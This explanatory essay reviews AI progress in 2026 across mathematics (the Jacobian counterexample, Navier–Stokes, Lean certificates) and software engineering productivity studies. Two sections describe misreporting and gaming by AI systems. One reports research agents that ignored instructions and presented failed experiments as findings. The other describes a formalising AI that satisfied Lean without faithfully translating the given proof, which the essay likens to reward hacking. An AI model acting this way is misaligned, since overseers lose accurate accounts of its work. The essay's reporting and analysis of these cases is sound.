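On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X and credited the company's model Claude Fable 5. The two-variable version of the conjecture dates from 1884 and the general version from 1939. Several well-known mathematicians had published proofs that turned out to be wrong.

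The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take some numbers and return the same number of outputs, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). Subtracting x² from the second number undoes it.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches a tiny region around a point. It is the determinant of a table showing how fast each output changes as each input changes. In the example, the table's rows are (1, 0) and (2x, 1), so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 2x = 1 at every point. If the determinant at a point is not zero, the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

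To disprove this, one needs a map with a constant, non-zero determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output, because then nothing can tell which input to return. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) explains that every counterexample must have this property. Alpöge's map takes three numbers, x, y and z, and has these outputs:

- First output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
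- Second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Alpöge gave three points that share an output, and checking them takes only fractions.

| Input (x, y, z) | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

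The determinant takes more work, but a substitution shortens it. Let u = 1 + xy and c = 2 − 3xy − x²z. Wherever x is not zero, the three outputs become

(u + u² − cu³) ÷ x², (2 + 4u − 3cu²) ÷ x, and cx.

The map now has two steps, from (x, y, z) to (x, u, c) and from there to the outputs, and the determinants of the steps multiply. The determinant of the step to (x, u, c) is −x³. For the step to the outputs, expanding the table gives 1/x³ times

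2 + (8 − 8)u + (8 − 8)u² + (12 − 9 − 3)cu² + (20 − 18 − 2)cu³ + (9 + 3 − 12)c²u⁴

The determinant of the whole map is therefore −x³ × 2/x³ = −2 wherever x is not zero. Because the determinant is a polynomial, it must also equal −2 where x is zero. The determinant is constant, yet three points have the same image, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because one can add variables and leave them unchanged. It remains open in two dimensions.

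Others confirmed the result almost at once. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. They dated their check 20 July and noted that Lean versions had appeared the same day.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. A general map of this kind, with terms of up to degree seven, has 360 coefficients to choose, and its determinant can have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, which must all be zero. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, concluded in the blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to find the map.

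Tao also explained why three points coincide. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic with factors L₁, L₂ and L₃ arises in three ways: L₁ times L₂L₃, L₂ times L₁L₃, and L₃ times L₁L₂. The counterexample is essentially this multiplication, restricted to a well-chosen set of polynomials that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for this equivalence.

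It is unclear how much the model contributed to the discovery. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem, and Alpöge has worked on related questions for a decade. A footnote in a later Anthropic post says only that the prompt included encouragement. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, written within days of the announcement, noted that the details were not public. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, told Mashable that one counterexample is far less significant than a proof of the conjecture would have been. But this kind of problem best fits the argument from checkability, because rejecting a bad guess takes almost no effort.

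### A proof with nothing to substitute

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a result with no such shortcut. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which equals zero at infinitely many points. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all of these points that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them lie on it. An unreleased version of Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 percent.

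To check that figure, a reader has to follow every step of the argument or rely on a proof checker to do it. Calculation isn't enough, because even if a computer found the first trillion zeros on the line, that wouldn't establish the proportion among infinitely many. Claude's software agents ran thousands of numerical checks, but such checks can only expose false claims.

Anthropic did both. Two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, two outside specialists, examined the paper at short notice. Another employee worked with Claude to produce a proof in Lean. This is close to the translation from informal to formal mathematics that Hilton thought necessary, though experts still had to judge what the result meant and how it related to earlier work.

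The difficulty grows with length. In May, Castelvecchi reported that current models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages. Luong said that Google's internal models did better and might soon reach ten pages, but that a hundred was beyond them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes the use of Lean, told Fortune in July that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because models tend to fill gaps between steps with plausible-sounding text (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). In September, OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium problems, with a proof of this longer kind.

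## 2026: forecasts for software engineering and the year's evidence

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei said he was about 90 percent sure that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in intellect and can use a computer as office workers do. He assigned half of the remaining 10 percent to disasters that could delay everybody, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the factories making AI chips. He assigned the other half to tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, or writing a novel.

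The difficulty of checking answers lowered Amodei's ten-year estimate by only about five percentage points, and it barely changed his dates. He was confident that AI would manage end-to-end coding in one or two years. For the "country of geniuses", which he thought could also edit Patel's videos, he had a 50/50 hunch of one to two years, or perhaps one to three. The main difference between the two forecasts is how sure he was. On these estimates, coding would lead other office work by about a year, which would be hard to confirm afterwards.

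In New Delhi that month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the same reason for expecting code and mathematics to be automated first, but he set no date.

### Memos, codebases and generalization

Patel thought that putting so much weight on verification implied doubt that the models generalize, since people become good at work whether or not anyone can check it. Amodei replied that training on checkable tasks was already improving models at uncheckable ones, so he was almost sure. If he was wrong, he expected the reason to be that much of the skill, but not all of it, had carried over.

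He compared this to the early history of language models. GPT-1, as he remembered it, learned mostly from fan fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression. Amodei expected reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

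The comparison with GPT-2 is imperfect because GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word, which any text already contains. Its developers could broaden its training by adding more text, whereas a company that broadens reinforcement learning needs a way to score each new task. Training on many more scored tasks may well help with unscored ones, but GPT-2 is not an example of that, and Amodei gave Patel no measurements.

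Patel also argued that even an AI that mastered everything checkable could not automate software engineering, because engineers write long memos about where a project should go. Amodei answered that writing such memos is the company's job, not the engineer's. He accepted that engineers write design documents, and said models were already pretty good at writing comments. But a design document has to argue for one way of building something over another, which a comment explaining a piece of code does not. Shortly afterwards, he listed memos among the end-to-end tasks that AI would take over. His forecast for coding therefore depends partly on the generalization Patel was questioning.

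Patel offered another explanation for why code came first: a codebase records nearly everything a new engineer would need months to learn, and a model can read it all at once. His video editors have no such record and spend months learning what he and his audience like. If he is right, code would have had an advantage even without tests. Amodei agreed that models learn a codebase by reading it. Code would be expected to come first under either explanation, so the fact that it did doesn't show which is right. Work with a thorough written record but no automatic check, such as a long-running legal case, would be a better test.

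### Cherny and the job title

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who created Claude Code, said on Lenny's Podcast that by the end of 2026 the title of software engineer would "start to go away" and people would be called builders instead (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). He also expected many other companies to have Claude write all of their code by then.

Cherny argued from his own experience, saying that Claude had written all of his code for months and that he had not edited a line by hand since November. He still read the code to check that it was correct and safe. He did not mention training on test results. He expected AI to spread to almost any work done on a computer because it could now use documents, email and Slack. As the creator of a coding tool, he is an unusually skilled user of it, so his habits are weak evidence about other programmers.

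The forecast about the job title was almost certain to come true, because only a few companies would need to rename their engineers. It is more useful to ask whether companies can let Claude write all their code, and the answer depends largely on the work that Cherny was still doing himself.

### Timing developers with and without AI

Patel doubted the productivity gains because of a METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

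Amodei replied that the gains at Anthropic were "really unambiguous", because the company saw the results every few months when it launched a model. That is better evidence than a feeling, but Patel pointed out that the leading companies kept overtaking one another, which would be odd if having the best coding model gave a company a large boost. Amodei answered that the boost had only just become big enough to matter. He estimated it at perhaps 5 percent six months earlier and 15 to 20 percent in February.

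METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the returning developers were now 18 percent faster with AI and the new ones 4 percent faster. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

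METR called these data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Leaving out a single task can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with it and 20 without. Together they take 47 hours with AI and 65 without, a saving of 28 percent. If the developer doesn't submit the tenth task, the trial finds no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, though it can't say by how much.

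Survey estimates are higher but less reliable. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial, which was running in March 2025 and found a slowdown, although with different people.

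### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to the shared code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

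The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The pull requests also became larger, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into more pieces.

How much of this was due to AI is less certain, because developers chose when and how much to use it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. If everyone opened 10 percent more pull requests one month because of pressure from above, that increase would cancel out. Their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46 percent. The gain was about 12 percent at first and grew over months of use. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet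 started using AI, gave about 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent was not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. This is reasonable, but the estimates still range from about 14 to 46 percent.

The gain was about 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and about 12 percent in older ones, which may have had no gain at all. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also took place on mature projects. Forecasts based on new projects may therefore be too optimistic about the old code that many companies depend on.

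The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also more often approved changes without commenting. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, but that measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet.

So even in coding, an automatic check did not settle whether a change was good enough to merge. The company had tests but still wanted someone to read the code, and when it ran short of people it used AI for part of the reading. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports a warning from the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, and that two AI systems with the same assumptions can share the same errors.

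He and his colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it. Spending on Claude Code alone reached $856 per developer in April 2026, up from $42 in July 2025.

### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the broadest study so far, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week of the previous year, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task) produced far more code, but the increase shrank at every step towards a finished product.

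| What the study counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A commentator could say that the same developers wrote 17 times as much code or that they released 30 percent more software. Most summaries of the study first quote the 180 percent increase in commits.

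Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production model in which AI and people supply inputs that cannot easily replace each other. A simplified version with one step and equal weights is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the code that AI helps to write and H is the human work that follows, such as review. Both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from the study's estimate of how easily one input can replace the other, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. If A becomes infinite, output still stops at about 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but for any weights there is a ceiling that more code can't lift, as under Amdahl's law.

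Patel had asked Amodei where the renaissance of software was. The study by Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces it examined, and a growing share of apps had hardly any users. MIT Sloan notes that downloads and user reviews did not rise to match the number of new apps. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether people take time to find new ones. Their data leave out software that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit may be.

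Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, reached a similar conclusion from the records of 718 firms, including code, task lists and calendars. AI raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry over to software output or employment. For agents, they traced the shortfall to code review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports 30 percent more lines of code, 23 percent more pull requests and no statistically significant increase in completed software. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

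None of these three studies assigned AI tools at random, but they used different data and all found that review limits the gains. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026 and the paper by Demirer and colleagues dates from May, so neither covers the stronger models of that summer. Better models could write code that needs less review or do more of the reviewing, and either change would allow larger gains.

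### The companies measure their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on how much AI contributes to building AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic had already reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, so leading work is evidently a much stricter standard than writing its code.

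OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks, which are usually easier to check.

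METR provided a partial outside check in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

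If 80 percent of a doubling comes from AI, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. This is far more than the 15 to 20 percent Amodei gave in February, though he was describing how much coding models speed up his company's work, while METR was measuring how fast test scores rise. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who correctly predicted that Amodei's forecast about 90 percent of code would fail, probably underestimated the speed-up in 2026. He had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on the thezvi newsletter.

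METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Employees also told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help and not yet through fully autonomous work. This fits Anthropic's 26 percent figure only if "leads" allows for substantial human involvement.

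The estimate uses an index of tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae reports METR's caution that the index may therefore overstate real improvement. The result supports the leaders' claim that AI would improve quickly at checkable work, but it can't show whether AI is also getting better at deciding which experiments are worth running.

### Bun: eleven days and a million checks

The clearest success of the year was in software that already had a good verifier. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), described how he used Claude to translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Zig programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes had often caused small memory leaks and occasionally crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects a large share of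 such mistakes before the program runs.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to rewrite it and could do little else in that time. Claude rewrote it in 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies working at once, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

The rewrite was possible because Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, and did not depend on the language of Bun's own code. The same tests could therefore be used on both the old version and the new one. On Linux there were 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. Willison (2026), who is not involved in Bun, also called the TypeScript tests crucial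 to the rewrite.

Sumner's hourly log adds up to almost 800,000 lines on 4 May, the first day of writing. By line count the job was nearly finished, but he noted that "absolutely none of it worked yet". Most of the remaining time went on fixing compiler errors and failing tests.

Sumner also made decisions that could not be settled by running tests. He chose to translate everything at once and keep the old program's structure. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began undoing one another's work, so he had the instructions rewritten. At least two other copies reviewed the work of each copy that wrote code, looking only for faults and without seeing its reasoning.

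Nineteen known faults got through and had to be fixed later. One involved a line that checks something and also adds a file to a list. In Zig the line always runs, but the Rust compiler leaves that kind of check out of the finished program, so the file was never added and a feature for web developers broke. The fault did not appear in the test version. Nineteen is a small number for a job of this size, but it includes only known faults.

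Sumner works for Anthropic and was using an early version of its Claude Fable 5, so he had an interest in the result. The new version is in real use, though. Claude Code runs on Bun, and in July Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy.

### Two rejected papers

Research has no equivalent of Bun's tests. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for model use, further money for computing and full access to the web. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues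 call this a shadow evaluation.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also ignored instructions about paper length and how long to spend exploring, and both runs spent less than half of the $3,000.

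The agents had a kind of check, since their instructions told them to get reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This complicates the argument from checkability, because the agents had a fairly accurate verdict and it did not help them much. A failing test in Bun showed which behaviour to fix, but an author who is told that the whole design is weak still has to think of a better one.

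Sumner also had a stronger model and 55 times the budget, and he watched the work and stepped in, while the research agents worked alone. Money or supervision may therefore explain some of the gap. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's coding software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a weakness in one model or its tools probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. With only two papers, the study is too small to estimate how often agents would fail.

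Kirgis and colleagues also list studies in which agents did beat human experts at AI research, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. In those studies, a program scored every attempt. AI therefore does some AI research work well and some badly, as it does in software engineering. Karpathy's shortcut of treating a task and a job as the same thing obscures this difference.

### Forecasts that are still open

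Several of the year's forecasts had not fallen due by early November 2026.

| Forecast | Made by | Latest due date |
|---|---|---|
| The title "software engineer" starts to disappear, and many companies have Claude write all their code | Cherny | 31 December 2026 |
| AI understands software well enough that engineers no longer need to know the underlying principles | Cherny | February 2028 |
| AI can do end-to-end coding | Amodei | February 2028 |
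| An automated AI researcher exists | OpenAI | March 2028 |
| A country of geniuses in a data center exists (a 50/50 hunch) | Amodei | February 2029 |

Amodei gave Patel two slightly different estimates of when the country of geniuses would arrive. He first said his hunch was one to three years, which means between early 2027 and early 2029. Later he said his hunch was still 2026 or perhaps 2027, as he had guessed in an earlier essay, but that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

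His forecast for end-to-end coding is about AI's capability, so slow adoption by companies would not refute it. This focus also makes the forecast easier to defend after the fact, because a supporter can cite a project like Bun and a critic can cite one where the agents failed. An outside test could follow the method of Kirgis and colleagues. A company would give an agent a feature that its engineers had built but not yet released, along with the design, setup and documentation, and those engineers would judge whether they would have accepted the result.

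## Autumn 2026: AI proofs that mathematicians struggle to check

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI model had solved one of the seven Millennium problems. In October it published 722 more mathematical manuscripts in one day, and then claimed three further major results. Lean accepted the proof of the Millennium problem, and few mathematicians doubt the result, but two months later mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument.

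### The Navier–Stokes proof

Engineers and weather forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. A real fluid can't do that, so a breakdown would mean the equations no longer described the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that breaks down. A smooth outside force sets the fluid moving from rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. It speeds up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. The hard part is keeping the force smooth while the speed grows without limit, because enormous terms in the equations have to cancel very precisely.

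The official problem lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. In A and B, a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly, while in C and D, a fluid with a smooth outside force can break down. OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D. A fluid at rest stays at rest if nothing pushes it, so the company's example depends entirely on the force. It is still unknown whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, but the official rules don't require an answer.

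OpenAI first described the result on a press call, before anyone outside the company could see the proof. Stan (2026) complained about this in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI posted a 166-page paper and a Lean version that anyone can run. The company did not intend to claim the prize.

About 10,000 copies of the model had worked together for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on what OpenAI charges for its best public model. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the Lean proof and check it. This was a very large advance. In July, Kevin Buzzard had still thought a delicate proof of about this length was beyond AI, and Patrick Shafto had tentatively expected the Millennium prizes to be won in 2027 or 2028.

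People at OpenAI still chose the problems and told different groups of agents to try to prove different statements. When the system solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. According to OpenAI, those ideas came from the agents.

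Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code had compiled as expected, so the community seemed to agree that the result was correct. That agreement was based on the Lean check, because few people, if any, could have followed all 166 pages by then.

### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, were working on closely related problems with AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted that they had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with an outside force. They published their papers with Lean proofs.

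Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method. He also said the company had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI, however, said that on 1 September it heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and that these inspired it to try all the open ones. It contacted the two mathematicians only after checking its proof in Lean, and it acknowledged that they had solved the forced Euler problem first.

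OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before the pair released it. It could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It also said the proofs "differ significantly", but Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

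The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the method earlier, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI admits, however, that the rumours influenced which problems it attempted. Lean can't show where the ideas came from, because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

The dispute also affects how impressive the result is as a fulfilled prediction. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. The system may have solved a problem that people were already close to solving, though doing so in four days is still remarkable.

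### What a Lean certificate covers

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from a few axioms. A careless or dishonest author could add an axiom, or use the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

It is harder to make sure that the theorem is the one its author had in mind. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved. It claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. In Lean, the conclusion for an even number n could look like this:

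`∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n`

The symbol ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and", so there must be two whole numbers p and q that are both prime and add up to n. Now suppose that someone types an arrow, which means "implies", in place of the second ∧:

`∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n`

This version requires only two numbers that add up to n if both are prime. The numbers 4 and 4 work for every n because they are not prime, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the file could be called "Goldbach". Accepting the proof would be correct, because this version is true, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

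A person who knows Lean would quickly notice the arrow. But the Navier–Stokes theorem depends on definitions of a smooth flow, its energy, an outside force and much else, and an error in any of them could have the same effect. To trust a certificate, somebody has to read the statement and all the definitions behind it. Certificates are valuable because this is much less work than reading the proof.

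### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Even if the Lean statement is right, the paper published with it may contain a different argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) opens with a small example. It gives a bad proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that neither factor can be negative.

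The factors are wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 but (x − 1)(x + 1)² equals −1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is indeed never negative when x is at least −1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write their bad argument as a Lean proof, it found the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted this proof, so anyone who took the result as a check of the written argument would have been misled.

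Such systems work in a loop. The AI receives the theorem in Lean and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof with the written one as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in the loop tests whether the two proofs make the same argument. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one. Doing so resembles reward hacking, because the AI satisfies the verifier without doing the translation it was asked for, though here the theorem it proves is true.

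Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. The first is in a lemma that bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives, which measure how fast it changes. The paper obtains this bound from m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the nearest Lean result needs m + 5 and is therefore slightly weaker.

The extra derivative comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers. Both proofs use one derivative before they reach the sum. The paper then uses three more to make the terms shrink like 1/r³, where r is a pair's distance from (0, 0). About 6r pairs lie between distance r and r + 1, so together they contribute about 6/r², and the total is finite. With only two derivatives, they would contribute about 6/r, and the total would be infinite. The Lean proof uses four on the sum, one more than it needs. The functions in this lemma are smooth,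 so they have as many derivatives as either proof needs, and the difference is probably harmless.

The second, larger difference concerns a limit on the effect of pressure, which helps show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's limit depends on one measure of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean proof uses a different argument to reach a limit that also depends on a second measure.

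Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. Anders Hansen, a mathematician at Cambridge and one of the three, did not expect the problem to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and mathematicians are trying to learn from the other.

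The three also argue, much more generally, that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing, which a faithful translation requires, is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and no computer can solve it. But a result about all possible texts is only weak evidence of how hard it is to translate one particular paper. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes, though they had told it where to look. They found checking by hand delicate and very slow.

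### 722 manuscripts in a day

OpenAI had released mathematical results more carefully that summer. On 1 August it published ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, each with a Lean certificate, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from algebra to theoretical computer science. Only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to the repository figure in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

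OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *‘Give this paper a good review’*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims and state assumptions more clearly. The company said it had found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credited outside experts.

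By the end of the first day, 17 of the 722 papers (2.4 percent) had been corrected or withdrawn, but that counts only the problems people had found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the majority that Lean had not checked.

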